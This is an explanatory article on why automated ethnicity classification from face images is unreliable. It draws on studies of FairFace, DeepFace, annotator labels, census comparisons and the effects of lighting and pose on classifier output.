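# Why automated ethnicity classification from images is unreliable

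## What does an ethnicity classifier do with a picture of a face?

An ethnicity classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a picture of a face to one of a fixed list of racial or ethnic groups. Researchers use these models to count who appears in films, adverts, books and computer-generated images, and to check whether other AI systems work equally well for everyone. Researchers use "race" and "ethnicity" interchangeably for the groups on the list. Classifiers can give one person different labels in different photographs, and they mislabel some groups far more often than others.

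A study of film posters shows why researchers automate ethnicity classification. *Ethnic Representation Analysis of Commercial Movie Posters* (Kagan, Levy and colleagues, 2022) set out to measure how the ethnic mix of actors on posters had changed over some sixty years. Earlier researchers had inspected posters by eye, about 150 at a time. Kagan and colleagues collected 125,439 posters from 31,054 films, found at least one face on 77,192 of them, and gathered almost 180,000 photographs of actors to match against those faces. At five seconds a photograph, one person would need 250 hours to sort the actors into groups, and a careful study would want several people to do it independently. The classifier they used, FairFace, labels five pictures in under two seconds on a modest graphics card, so it can label the whole collection in less than a day. Based on these labels, the study found, among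 other things, that White actors still made up 77% of the faces on posters in the current decade, and that posters from 2020 and 2021 came close to the makeup of the US population.

FairFace is both a dataset of labelled faces and the classifier that its creators trained on it. *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most widely used tool of its kind. According to *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, companies once sold similar services, but most withdrew them after embarrassing failures. The other free tool that turns up often is DeepFace, an open-source Python package for analysing faces. The package's page, *deepface* (Serengil), lists six groups for its ethnicity classifier: Asian, White, Middle Eastern, Indian, Latino and Black.

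### From picture to label

The software first runs a detector, which draws a box around anything in the picture that looks enough like a face. FairFace comes with a detector from dlib, an open-source toolkit, while DeepFace offers more than a dozen. Pictures with no detected face are normally dropped, and they are not a random sample, so this step already affects who gets counted. In August 2019, Kärkkäinen and Joo sent 7,476 faces, with equal numbers from each group, to four commercial face-analysis services. Amazon's detector found every face, while Microsoft's found 81%, ranging from 74% for Black men to 89% for Southeast Asian women.

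Image style matters at this stage too. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, used FairFace to study 56,000 faces from eight image generators. When the detector found no face, they discarded the picture and generated another. Prompts for a fearful person lost the most pictures, since several generators often drew frightened people with both hands over their faces. Cartoon-style pictures never reached the classifier. The resulting percentages therefore describe only the generators' photorealistic, unobstructed faces.

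Once the software has a box around the face, it rotates and scales the face so that the eyes sit in a standard position, and crops away most of the rest of the picture. FairFace's standard crop leaves a thin margin, so the classifier has less information than a person looking at the original photograph, who can also use clothing, setting and the other people in the picture. The software then resizes the crop to a fixed size, which for DeepFace's classifier is 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the face is now a list of 150,528 numbers.

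Those numbers describe pixels, and nearly all of them change when the lighting does. A neural network therefore condenses them into a much shorter list, called an embedding or feature vector, which ideally stays much the same across photographs of one face. For example, one dlib network that Kärkkäinen and Joo used to compare datasets produces 128 numbers per face. Nobody decides in advance what each number stands for. Training adjusts the network until the numbers are useful for the task, so they can reflect anything in the training pictures that helps to tell the labelled groups apart, including things unrelated to the face.

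Developers reach this stage in different ways. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a standard network design, ResNet-34, directly on their labelled faces. DeepFace's classifier was adapted from VGG-Face, a network trained to recognise individual people. *Race and Ethnicity Prediction in Keras*, a tutorial by DeepFace's developer, describes freezing the early layers, retraining the last seven, and replacing the network's 2,622 outputs with six, one for each group.

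The final stage of the network turns the embedding into a raw score for each group on the list. A formula called softmax then converts the raw scores into shares that add up to 100%:

share of a group = e^(its raw score) ÷ the sum of e^(raw score) over all listed groups

Suppose a four-group classifier gives one face raw scores of 2.0 for White, 1.8 for Indian, 0.1 for Asian and −0.5 for Black. It converts these scores to shares of 49%, 40%, 7% and 4%, and outputs "White". If the raw score for Indian had been 0.3 higher, the label would have been "Indian". A study that stores only the label loses the 40% share for Indian and counts this face the same as one with a 99% share for White.

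Some studies apply their own rule to the classifier's output. Kagan and colleagues had up to three photographs of each actor, so they averaged each group's share across the photographs and chose the group with the highest average. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025), a social science study, used both FairFace's four-group and seven-group models and coded a person as Black if either model gave that label. This rule can raise the count of Black people above what either model would give alone but never lower it, which is one good reason why the study also had human raters check the result.

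### No answer outside the list

Because the shares must add up to 100% over the listed groups, the classifier always favors at least one group. It cannot output "cannot tell" or "none of these" unless a developer adds that option. Softmax makes this worse because subtracting the same amount from every raw score leaves the shares unchanged. A face that strongly matches two groups and a blurred smudge that matches none can therefore get identical percentages.

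The list of categories leaves some people out. Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the US Census Bureau's categories and split some of them further, but they dropped Native Americans and Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders because they found very few pictures of either group. FairFace still labels a photograph of a Samoan actor, and the label must be wrong. The four-group model also has to mislabel Latino and Middle Eastern faces, because its only categories are White, Black, Asian and Indian.

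Newer systems that take a picture and a question and reply in words could decline to classify a face, but they may not do so in practice. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026), the diffusion-based models gave a valid FairFace label in all 1,988 answers of every run when asked to classify FairFace pictures.

A model can be allowed to abstain, a remedy statisticians have known since at least 1970. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods for this and separates two reasons to abstain. The first is ambiguity, where the features do not determine the answer, as when faces that look much the same have different labels in the training data. More data of the same kind does not fix this. The second is novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data, such as a painted face given to a model trained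 on photographs.

Ambiguity and novelty call for different checks. For ambiguity, a developer can set a cut-off on the winning share. With a cut-off of 70%, the face in the example above would get no label. A cut-off is less effective at catching novelty, because softmax can turn weak evidence into a large winning share. A common solution is a separate filter that compares each new picture with the training set before the classifier runs. FairFace outputs a confidence score for every group, so its users can apply a cut-off themselves, but its label column is filled in whatever the scores are.

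### How FairFace got its labels

A classifier can only reproduce the kind of label it learned from, so it matters how the labels came about. Kärkkäinen and Joo built the FairFace dataset because most large face datasets drew on celebrities, politicians and news photographs, and around 80% of the faces in them were light-skinned. FairFace has 108,501 images, spread roughly evenly over seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Most come from a public collection of Flickr photographs, and the rest from sources such as Twitter and online newspapers.

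To reach that balance, they first labelled 7,125 faces drawn at random from the Flickr collection to estimate the ethnic mix of each country's photographs. They then adjusted how many pictures they took from each country, and stopped taking any from the US and Europe once they had enough White faces. This worked, but it probably also linked ethnic group and place more closely in the dataset than they are linked among the residents of one mixed city. Photographs from different places can differ in cameras, light and setting as well as in faces.

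The labels came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Three workers judged each face, and a group chosen by at least two of them became the label. If all three differed, three new workers judged the picture, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded it if those workers did not agree either.

Requiring two of three workers to agree is a loose test. With seven groups to choose from, at least two of three people guessing at random would match 39% of the time. If all three workers are torn between the same two groups, say White and Latino, at least two will always agree. The rule can therefore discard only faces that draw three or more different answers, and it keeps many on which a fourth worker might have disagreed.

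Kärkkäinen and Joo considered the labels still noisy, so they trained a model on them, ran it on the same dataset, and rechecked by hand every image on which the model and the workers disagreed. This check is good at catching careless errors, but it cannot catch mistakes that the workers and the model share, because images on which they agreed were not rechecked.

The result is perceived ethnicity, the group that observers assign to a person based on appearance. Nobody asked the people in the photographs their ethnicity, and their answers might have differed. In the 2021 published version of their paper, Kärkkäinen and Joo acknowledge the annotators' subjectivity as a potential drawback.

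Only part of this work is public. The release has about 97,000 images, but Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues report that the training code is unavailable and that several attempts to reproduce the classifier, including their own, have failed. DeepFace's classifier was also trained on FairFace's labels. Its developer's tutorial describes training on FairFace alone, while Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues say that it also used UTKFace, a smaller face dataset.

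### Counting the mistakes

Researchers measure a classifier's performance by comparing its labels with reference labels that they treat as true. Depending on the study, the reference labels record either the ethnicity other people perceive or the one the person identifies with.

| | Labelled A | Labelled B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly A | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Truly B | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

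A group's base rate is its true share of the images. Here it is 90% for A and 10% for B.

Accuracy is the share of all faces that get the right label, which here is 810 plus 90 out of 1,000, or 90%. Papers quote this figure most readily, but a program that labelled every face A would also score 90% on this set. The developer of DeepFace, whose classifier reached 68% accuracy on its test images, warns in *Race and Ethnicity Prediction in Keras* that accuracy alone means nothing and that readers need precision and recall.

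Recall is the share of a group's members that the classifier assigns to that group. The classifier correctly labels 810 of the 900 members of A and 90 of the 100 members of B, so its recall is 90% for both groups. The program that labels everyone A has a recall of zero for B, which makes its failure obvious.

Precision is the share of the faces assigned to a group that actually belong to it. Of the 820 faces labelled A, 810 are A, a precision of 99%. Of the 180 labelled B, only 90 are B, a precision of 50%, even though the classifier correctly labels nine out of ten members of each group.

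A table of this kind, with true groups down the side and labels across the top, is a confusion matrix. Some papers print the counts. Others, Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues among them, turn each row into shares, so that the matrix gives, for each true group, the share of its members that received each label. In that form row A reads 90% and 10%, row B reads 10% and 90%, and each row adds up to 100%. Recall sits on the diagonal, where the true group and the label match. Precision cannot be worked out from the shares alone, because dividing by the row totals removes the base rates. To get precision back, one has to supply them:

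precision for B = (base rate of B × recall for B) ÷ share of all faces labelled B

In the example, 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.18, or 50%, of the faces labelled as group B belong to that group. The classifier labels 18% of the 1,000 faces as group B, so reporting its labels uncorrected would overstate the group's true share, which is 10%.

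## Who decides which ethnicity label is correct?

Recall and precision assume that every face has a correct label. The worked example took it as given that 900 people were "truly A". In a real evaluation, someone has to assign these labels, and there are three common ways to do it.

A researcher can ask the person, which gives self-identified ethnicity, or ask observers, which gives perceived ethnicity. The easiest method is to download a dataset and treat its annotators' labels as correct. Developers usually measure the accuracy of ethnicity classifiers this way, and DeepFace's 68% accuracy is one example.

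Annotators' labels are a narrow form of perceived ethnicity. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) uses the term "observed race" for FairFace's labels, which depend on who judged each picture and which groups they could choose from.

Some newer datasets don't use human annotators. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used caption keywords to select seven million pictures of people from a web collection, a million for each group, and accepted a label when three AI models all chose the group the caption suggested. A classifier trained on those labels learns from cases where the models and the caption writer agree, which favors people whose appearance the models already associate with their group.

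The choice of target matters because a classifier that matches one target well may match another poorly. Suppose a classifier agrees with its annotators on 90% of Latino faces, and the annotators agree with the people themselves on 80%. The classifier could then agree with the people themselves on anywhere from 70% to 90% of the faces, depending on where its disagreements with the annotators fall, which the benchmark score doesn't show.

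### How often observers match people's own answers

The largest comparison of answers from households and outsiders uses the US census. When a household does not respond, a census worker visits, and after at least three failed attempts may ask a neighbor, a building manager or another outsider. Porter, Liebler and Noon (2015), in *An outside view*, linked the records of 3.7 million people whose own household answered one census, in 2000 or 2010, while an outsider answered the other. Race and Hispanic origin both matched in 90% of cases.

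That average hides large differences between groups. The table compares the census figures with two other American comparisons. *Shades of Race* (Feliciano, 2016) had students judge photographs from 4,676 profiles on the dating site Match.com, whose owners had selected their own race. At least seven students coded each profile, and its figures are the average share of students who picked the owner's own group. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards* compares observed with self-reported race in about 966,000 records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

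| Person's own answer | Neighbors and other outsiders, census | Students, dating photographs | Observers, veterans' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| Black | 94% | 97% | 94% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 86% | about 80% | 86% |
| Asian | 88% | not studied | 35% (one group with Pacific Islanders) |
| Pacific Islander | 62% | not studied | 35% (one group with Asians) |
| American Indian | 62% | not studied | 32% |

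These figures are recall, as the previous section uses the term, but for human observers instead of a classifier. Precision can be just as poor. Only 48% of the veterans whom observers had recorded as American Indian described themselves that way.

The high figure for White people is less impressive than it looks, because about 70% of the people in the census comparison were White and an outsider who always answered "White" would have matched all of them. Black people made up 15%, so 94% is much harder to reach by guessing. Porter and colleagues found that outsiders who answered wrongly often named a group that was common in the neighborhood.

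The census outsiders also had advantages that a classifier lacks. All of them knew the person's first and last name, which may have helped them classify Asian and Hispanic people in particular, and many could see the home and the rest of the family. Some mismatches, though, come from people changing their own answers in the ten years between the two reports, not from observers' mistakes. American Indians, Pacific Islanders and multiracial people change their answers more than most, and these are also the groups with low match rates.

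Observers do worst with people who belong to more than one group. Of the people whose households had called them both Black and White, outsiders reported only 36% as being of more than one race, and about as many as Black alone. Of those whose households had called them both American Indian and White, outsiders reported 8% as being of more than one race and 78% as White alone. Feliciano found the same pattern with photographs: in 59% of the profiles whose owners had ticked both Black and White, most observers saw only a Black person. A classifier that can name only one group makes this error for everyone who belongs to more than one.

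### Four datasets, four versions of the same categories

Even if annotators only approximate people's own answers, their labels might be consistent with each other. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested this with four face datasets used to check computer vision systems for bias: FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW. All four have categories for Black, White, East Asian and South Asian people, once FairFace's two Asian groups are merged.

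Khan and Fu reasoned that a classifier trained on a dataset picks up the rules by which its annotators assigned groups. Four classifiers, one per dataset, can then judge the same face, and their disagreements reveal differences between the datasets. They aligned all the faces in the same way and trained the same network design, ResNet-50, on 80% of each dataset. The remaining 20% served to test each classifier on its own dataset. These are the shares of faces on which each classifier matched the annotators' label:

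| Trained on | Tested on BFW | Tested on FairFace | Tested on LAOFIW | Tested on RFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 64.1% | 71.4% | 81.1% |
| FairFace | 77.9% | 85.7% | 78.2% | 87.0% |
| LAOFIW | 83.0% | 64.4% | 80.9% | 82.0% |
| RFW | 89.5% | 74.8% | 78.1% | 93.0% |

The classifier trained on BFW scored 90% on BFW pictures but averaged 72% on pictures from the other datasets. Guessing among four equally common groups would score 25%, so each group's label clearly has a core meaning common to the datasets. BFW has 20,000 pictures of only 800 people, and Khan and Fu concluded that the number of different people in a dataset matters much more than the number of pictures.

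A drop like this has two possible causes. The annotators of two datasets may put similar faces in different groups, or the test faces may be unlike any in the classifier's training data. To tell these apart, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a new classifier on each third. If gaps in the training data were the problem, these classifiers should disagree a lot, since each was trained on far fewer faces.

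Khan and Fu measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. On FairFace's pictures, the average kappa was 0.60 among classifiers trained on thirds of a single dataset and 0.55 among the four classifiers trained on whole datasets. The first group also agreed more on the other three sets of pictures, by 0.02 to 0.07. However, classifiers trained on thirds of LAOFIW agreed less with one another than the four trained on whole datasets did. Khan and Fu took the overall pattern as evidence of conflicting rules, which is plausible, but the margins are small. Three classifiers trained on thirds of one dataset also share its gaps, so they may agree about an unfamiliar face and all be wrong.

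The four classifiers, which were trained differently, agreed more about some groups than others. Averaged over the datasets, kappa was 0.78 for faces labeled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.645 for South Asian and 0.615 for White. The highest single value was 0.90, for Black faces in RFW, and the lowest was 0.44, for White faces in FairFace. The classifiers agreed least on FairFace's images in all four groups, although FairFace is the standard source of labels for this kind of work.

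The classifiers also disagreed repeatedly about particular people. BFW and RFW contain several pictures of each person, so Khan and Fu could pool the predictions for each one. Someone with 25 pictures received 100 predictions, four per picture, and scored 0.9 if 90 of them were "White." Every group contained many people with scores near 1 and a substantial number with low scores. Occasional bad pictures don't explain this pattern, because they would have spread the conflicts thinly over everyone. Among people labeled White, the classifiers were most likely to agree on those with blond hair.

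Khan and Fu suspected that the agreement on Black faces came from a narrow selection of faces. They collected 298 faces by hand from eight ethnic groups, using lists of public figures, festival photographs and travel photography, and ran the four classifiers on them. Kappa was 0.96 for Koreans, 0.94 for Icelanders, 0.89 for Gambians and 0.70 for Bengalis, but only 0.58 for Ethiopians, 0.49 for Sardinians, 0.47 for Filipinos and 0.35 for the Baloch, a people of western South Asia. One explanation Khan and Fu offer for the gap between Gambians and Ethiopians is that most African Americans have West or Central African ancestry, so datasets heavy with American pictures would contain few East African faces.

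With 27 to 49 faces per group, the exact values are imprecise, but the gap between 0.96 and 0.35 is too wide for sample size alone to explain. The gap makes high agreement between classifiers on Black faces weaker evidence that the group is easy to recognize. The datasets may instead all contain the same sort of face, in which case people who look different will get unreliable labels, and no benchmark built from those datasets would expose the problem.

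### Does a face contain an ethnicity?

Some scholars think better annotators would not solve this. Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, argue that race is a political category that people and institutions assign to bodies, not an inherent property of a person. Visible features play a part in the assignment, but so do social class, ancestry and the categories that a country's laws make available, which a cropped photograph does not show.

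A person's ethnicity label can change while their face does not, and a photograph cannot settle which label is correct in such cases. In 1923 the US Supreme Court refused citizenship to Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in Punjab, ruling that he was Caucasian but not white. The 1890 census had a category for people who were "one-fourth black", later censuses counted "mulattoes", and in 1930 the census put everyone with any known African ancestry under "Negro". A Latin American of European descent who moves to the United States is classified as Hispanic on arrival.

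Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that even the official way of determining a person's race has changed. US census takers decided it themselves until 1960, when the census began asking people instead. A sociologist quoted in the paper calls this change a "fundamental redefinition of race".

People's own answers are not a fixed truth either. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian face recognition benchmark, uses the race that politicians declared in official records. Its self-declared labels are unusual, but its creators warn that electoral quotas and public funding may influence what candidates declare. Benthall and Haynes want every label in a dataset to come with a record of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances.

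Faces carry some information about ethnicity, since observers' labels match the self-reported answers of more than 90% of Black Americans. The labels match because observers and the people they observe share a convention about who counts as Black. Where the convention is weaker or contested, as with American Indians, observers' labels match people's own answers much less often. Classifiers are therefore least reliable when used outside the country, period or population whose conventions their annotators followed.

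The critics disagree about the remedy. Benthall and Haynes would let an algorithm find groups that society has segregated, using data on appearance, class and origin, and correct unfairness between those groups without naming races. Hanna and colleagues object that race, though socially constructed, still affects people's lives, so replacing it with "race-like" categories does not address the problem. They also expect people to read the new groups as races anyway.

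In *Position*, Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) propose dropping fixed categories altogether. They argue that machine learning has exported American census categories to places where they do not fit, particularly Europe, and that fixed categories erase mixed-race people. They would instead measure the traits that drive discrimination in each setting, such as skin tone, facial features, language or nationality, and choose those traits with the communities affected.

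Feliciano's data partly support this. Skin color predicted how observers classified a photograph far better than any other feature. Going from light to dark skin raised the probability of being seen as Black by 76 percentage points, while nose shape made no difference. But skin color alone did not determine the classification, as observers mostly put people with light skin, full lips and braided or kinky hair in a mixed or "other" group. A study of film casting that recorded only skin tone also could not measure how often Asian or Latino actors appear, and language and nationality are not visible in a still picture.

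### When perceived ethnicity is the right target

Researchers who use classifiers can fairly reply to much of this that some studies need to measure how others perceive a person's ethnicity. A security guard who follows a customer around a shop acts on an impression, without asking how the customer identifies, so a study of the guard's behavior needs a measure of that impression. Porter and colleagues think that most discrimination probably works this way. Feliciano cites research in which the race that others saw in a person mattered more for that person's health than the race the person claimed.

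Hanna and colleagues accept the point and make it more precise. They match each way of measuring race to the questions it suits:

- Race as observers judge it from appearance suits studies of racial profiling and of discrimination in public places.
- Race as observers judge it after some interaction, when they have heard an accent or a surname, suits studies of discrimination in jobs and housing.
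- The box a person ticks on a form suits population statistics and rates of disease.
- Identity in a person's own words suits research on voting and political mobilization.

Under this scheme, perceived ethnicity is the right target for a study of what audiences see in films, adverts and picture books. It is the only possible target for computer-generated faces, because there is no real person to ask. Observers may agree well on these faces. *SynPAIN* (2025), a dataset of synthetic faces showing pain, reports that two annotators matched its intended ethnic labels on 93% and 90.5% of the pictures, with a kappa of 0.92. Agreement may be high partly because image generators tend to produce typical-looking members of a group. Khan and Fu's classifiers also agreed most on typical-looking faces.

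This reply holds only if the classifier reproduces the perceptions of the audience in question. FairFace imperfectly reproduces those of workers on one American website, but audiences differ. Feliciano's 29 observers, 24 of them women, sorted the same kind of photographs into categories in different proportions depending on their own gender and race. Khan and Fu note that someone who is Black in the United States may not be Black in Brazil. A study of how Brazilian viewers see an advert would therefore need Brazilian viewers to check the labels.

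A study of whether a studio hires Latino actors needs the actors' own ethnicity, not an observer's impression of it. In Feliciano's study, about one in five judgments of Latino daters put them in some other group. Decisions about individuals can't rely on a stranger's impression either, since it doesn't determine whether someone is entitled to a scholarship or a place on a tribal roll.

Comparisons with the census are especially easy to get wrong. The film-poster study compared its classifier's labels with the makeup of the US population, but the labels estimate how actors look to observers, whereas the census mostly records what households report about themselves. On average, 80% of Feliciano's observers identified a Latino dater as Latino, and 6% mistook a White dater for Latino. In a cast of 90 White and 10 Latino actors, a classifier that imitated those observers exactly would label about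 13 actors Latino, 8 of the Latino actors and 5 of the White ones. Compared with a population in which 10% identify as Latino, the cast would appear to over-represent Latinos by about a third, even though the classifier had made no mistake about how the actors look to observers.

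## Why can the same person be labelled differently in two photographs?

A classifier can give the same person different labels in different photographs. The embedding, the set of numbers it uses to represent a face, should stay about the same across photographs of one person, but lighting, pose and image quality can still change it, and so change the label.

If a person's two highest scores are close, a small change in them is enough to change the label. In the earlier four-group example, a shift of a little over 0.2 between the two highest raw scores would do it. For a face with a 99% share for White, the shift would have to be at least 4.6. Changes in light or pose should therefore change some people's labels often and other people's almost never. This fits Khan and Fu's finding that their classifiers repeatedly disagreed about particular people.

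### What a pixel's brightness records

The brightness of a pixel on a face depends on how much light the skin reflects, how much light reaches it, and what the camera does with the result. Feng, Bolkart and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation*, write the first two as a product:

pixel brightness = skin reflectance × light reaching the skin

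In a room with 100 units of light, skin that reflects 40% of the light sends 40 units to the camera. Skin that reflects 20% sends the same 40 units in a room with 200. The photograph records only the product of light and reflectance, so dark skin in bright light and light skin in dim light can produce the same pixels. Even a larger network cannot recover the skin's reflectance from those pixels. It can only estimate it based on the combinations of skin and light that were common in its training pictures.

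Cameras also change how a face looks in a photograph. They set an exposure, correct for the tint of the light and often process faces further, and a picture from the web rarely comes with a record of these steps. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on 345 volunteers, 181 of whom identified as Black and 164 as White. The researchers pressed a color meter against each volunteer's cheekbones. The meter supplies its own light, so the room does not affect the reading. They then measured the lightness of the same faces in photographs from many different cameras, on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). All the photographs came from one test facility with standard office lighting, and some were taken up to five years earlier.

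A volunteer's lightest and darkest photographs differed in lightness by an average of 38 units among Black volunteers and 39 among White ones, while the two groups' averages differed by only 13. Each person had about 18 photographs, and two chosen at random would usually differ by less than these extremes. The room lighting was the same throughout, so it explains little of the spread. Differences between cameras mattered most, since the spread shrank more when Howard and colleagues adjusted for each camera's average than when they restricted the photographs to a single day.

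They also tried to separate the two groups by lightness alone, setting the cut-off so that both groups had the same error rate. This misclassified 9.8% of volunteers using the meter's readings and 32% using the photographs.

### Turning skin color into a number

To measure skin tone without human judges, researchers usually compute the Individual Typology Angle (ITA). *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer, 2021) calculates it by averaging the color of the skin pixels and converting the average to two numbers. L* is lightness, from 0 to 100, and b* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive).

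ITA = arctan((L* − 50) ÷ b*), in degrees

A higher angle means lighter skin. Six classes divide the scale: very light, light, intermediate, tan, brown and dark.

A face with an L* of 65 and a b* of 18 has an individual typology angle of about 40°, the arctangent of (65 − 50)/18. If dimmer light lowers L* to 55, b* falls to about 16 and the angle to about 18°. The usual cut-offs put intermediate skin between 28° and 41° and tan skin between 10° and 28°, so the person moves from intermediate to tan although their skin hasn't changed. The drop in L* takes only about a third less light, because L* measures perceived lightness, not the physical amount of light.

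A scheme with fewer classes has fewer boundaries at which a label can change. *TrustSkin* (2025), a study of fairness in emotion recognition, uses three classes, with cut-offs at an L* of 37 and 67. Under that scheme the example face is medium in both pictures, but the same loss of light would move a face with an L* of 70 from light to medium. The label also depends on which skin pixels are measured. *True to Tone?* (2026), a study of virtual humans made from photographs, computed ITA in four ways for each picture. Because the four results could put one person in different classes, the researchers chose each picture's class by majority vote.

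A reference of known color in the picture solves much of the problem. Krishnapriya and colleagues used mugshots with a standard gray background, which should measure 119 in the red, green and blue channels. If the background averages 95, the software multiplies every pixel, including those of the face, by 119 ÷ 95, or 1.25. After this correction, and with class boundaries adjusted to their pictures, the automatic ratings agreed with human ratings in at least 96% of cases. Howard and colleagues used a single camera and a similar background, and raised the correlation between photographs and meter readings from 0.45 to 0.92. Film stills and Flickr pictures have no such reference, and designers may recolor a picture on purpose.

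The rest of the scene can partly replace a gray card as a guide to the lighting. Feng and colleagues rendered 206 scanned heads in 50 lighting environments and tested six programs that reconstruct a face's color from a cropped picture. Four of the six made by far their largest errors on the darkest skin. One was off by 8° to 11° of ITA on the four lightest skin types and by 70° on the darkest, because such programs tend to reconstruct dark skin as lighter skin in dim light. Feng and colleagues' own program, which also used the whole scene and a more balanced set of reference faces, had errors of 11° to 18° across all skin types. An ethnicity classifier that receives only a tight crop lacks the scene's information about the lighting.

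People looking at a whole photograph judge skin tone better than pixel averages do. For *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues photographed 19 people in varied poses and lighting. They took all the pictures of each person within four hours so that skin tone would not change with the season. Matching the average skin pixel to the nearest step on a ten-step skin tone scale gave poor results, even when the researchers drew the box around the skin by hand. Trained annotators in five countries mostly came close to the rating of the scale's creator, even on badly lit pictures.

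In the experiments reported in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024), ratings of skin tone shifted with the race of the person in the picture, by the equivalent of 13 units of L* (lightness) on one rating scale and 18 on another. Raters appear to use their impression of a person's race when judging skin tone, so skin tone ratings are not a fully independent check on ethnicity labels.

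Even perfect skin measurements would not make a good ethnicity classifier. Kärkkäinen and Joo plotted ITA, a measure of skin color, for each group in FairFace and found that it did not help distinguish East Asian from White faces, or many other pairs of groups. They add that skin color varies widely within each group and that one person's skin can change over time. A classifier must therefore also use the shape and detail of the face.

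### What pose, expression and blur remove

Alignment corrects some changes of pose. Rotating the crop until the eyes are level corrects for a tilted head, and rescaling it corrects for distance from the camera. Neither corrects for a head turned to the side, which hides part of the far cheek and changes the outline of the nose. Turning the head also brings the eyes closer together in the picture, so software that scales faces by the distance between the eyes will enlarge the rest of the face.

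Most of the evidence on head angle comes from face recognition, where software matches pictures of the same person. *Reconstruction-Based Disentanglement for Pose-invariant Face Recognition* (2017) used photographs of 337 people, taken at camera angles 15° apart. Several methods designed to handle changes in pose did well on faces turned up to 30° from the camera and much worse beyond that. Recognition has improved since 2017, and classifying ethnicity is an easier task than identifying one person among hundreds, so 30° is not necessarily the limit for an ethnicity classifier.

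Expressions also change the shape of the face. A smile lifts the cheeks, narrows the eyes and widens the mouth and nose. Wei and colleagues tested FairFace on generated faces with six expressions and found that its recall for White faces ranged from 70% to 80%. Confusion between Asian and White faces stayed at 2% or less for every expression. The range in recall comes from different generated faces, so it mixes the effect of expression with differences between the faces.

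Sunglasses, masks, hair and hands hide parts of the face, though the visible parts can still carry information. *Periocular Soft Biometrics* (2026), a survey of what software can infer from the area around the eyes, includes a classifier that reached 97% accuracy on three ethnic groups using close-up infrared pictures made for iris scanning. The survey reports lower accuracy on everyday pictures with five groups, and says the harder pictures and the extra groups may both have contributed.

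Small pictures lose fine detail. FairFace accepted faces as small as 50 by 50 pixels, which Kärkkäinen and Joo considered still recognizable and useful for making the classifier robust. Enlarging such a face from 2,500 pixels to the 224 by 224 (about 50,000) that DeepFace's classifier needs adds no information.

Loss of image detail may affect ethnicity classification more than classification of other attributes. *Analyzing Covariate Influence on Gender and Race Prediction from Near-Infrared Ocular Images* (2018) reports that as researchers increasingly blurred infrared pictures of eyes, accuracy fell faster for race than for gender. They concluded that the cues for race are finer. These pictures show the texture of the iris, which is hard to see in an ordinary portrait, so the size of the effect may be different for faces.

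Bad exposure has a similar effect to blur. Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, found that very dark and very bright face images give software less information. They recommend adjusting the lighting for each person, because the same studio lighting left African-American faces much darker in the picture than White ones.

Poor picture quality can also stop the classifier from detecting a face, so the same person can be counted in one photograph and missing from the statistics in another. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) added noise, blur, simulated weather and digital damage to 66,662 pictures and sent over five million versions to the face detectors of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The damage changed the number of faces found in at least 7% of cases for every combination of detector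 and dataset. In one dataset, errors were about 60% more likely for people in dim light and about 25% more likely for people with darker skin.

### Experiments that hold the person fixed

The clearest way to isolate these effects is to photograph the same people while changing only the head angle or the light, but few researchers have done this with ethnicity classifiers.

In *Learned Features are better for Ethnicity Classification*, Anwar and Islam (2017) trained a simple classifier to separate Asian, Black and White faces using embeddings from VGG-Face, the network that DeepFace's classifier is also based on. They left VGG-Face unchanged and used training pictures with neutral expressions. For each test, they trained the classifier on nine face databases and tested it on a tenth, so none of the test subjects were in the training data.

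One of the ten databases, FERET, has separate sets of frontal pictures, frontal pictures with a changed expression, and pictures with the head turned by 15°. The reported accuracies work out to these numbers of mistakes:

| FERET pictures | Asian | Black | White | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 2 of 130 | 0 of 75 | 0 of 605 | 2 of 810 |
| Changed expression | 5 of 124 | 0 of 70 | 6 of 602 | 11 of 796 |
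| Head turned 15° | 2 of 156 | 0 of 64 | 11 of 562 | 13 of 782 |

The error rate rose from 0.2% to 1.7%, which is still low. But the test used studio portraits, three groups that are among the easiest to tell apart, and a turn of only 15°, so it is weak evidence of how often errors occur in street photographs of people in half profile.

Lighting reduced accuracy more. Accuracy was low on a Chinese database with 1,341 pictures under varied lighting, and the mistakes came from faces that were lit from below or left partly dark. Anwar and Islam nevertheless call their method robust to lighting, which fits their moderate conditions better than these extreme ones.

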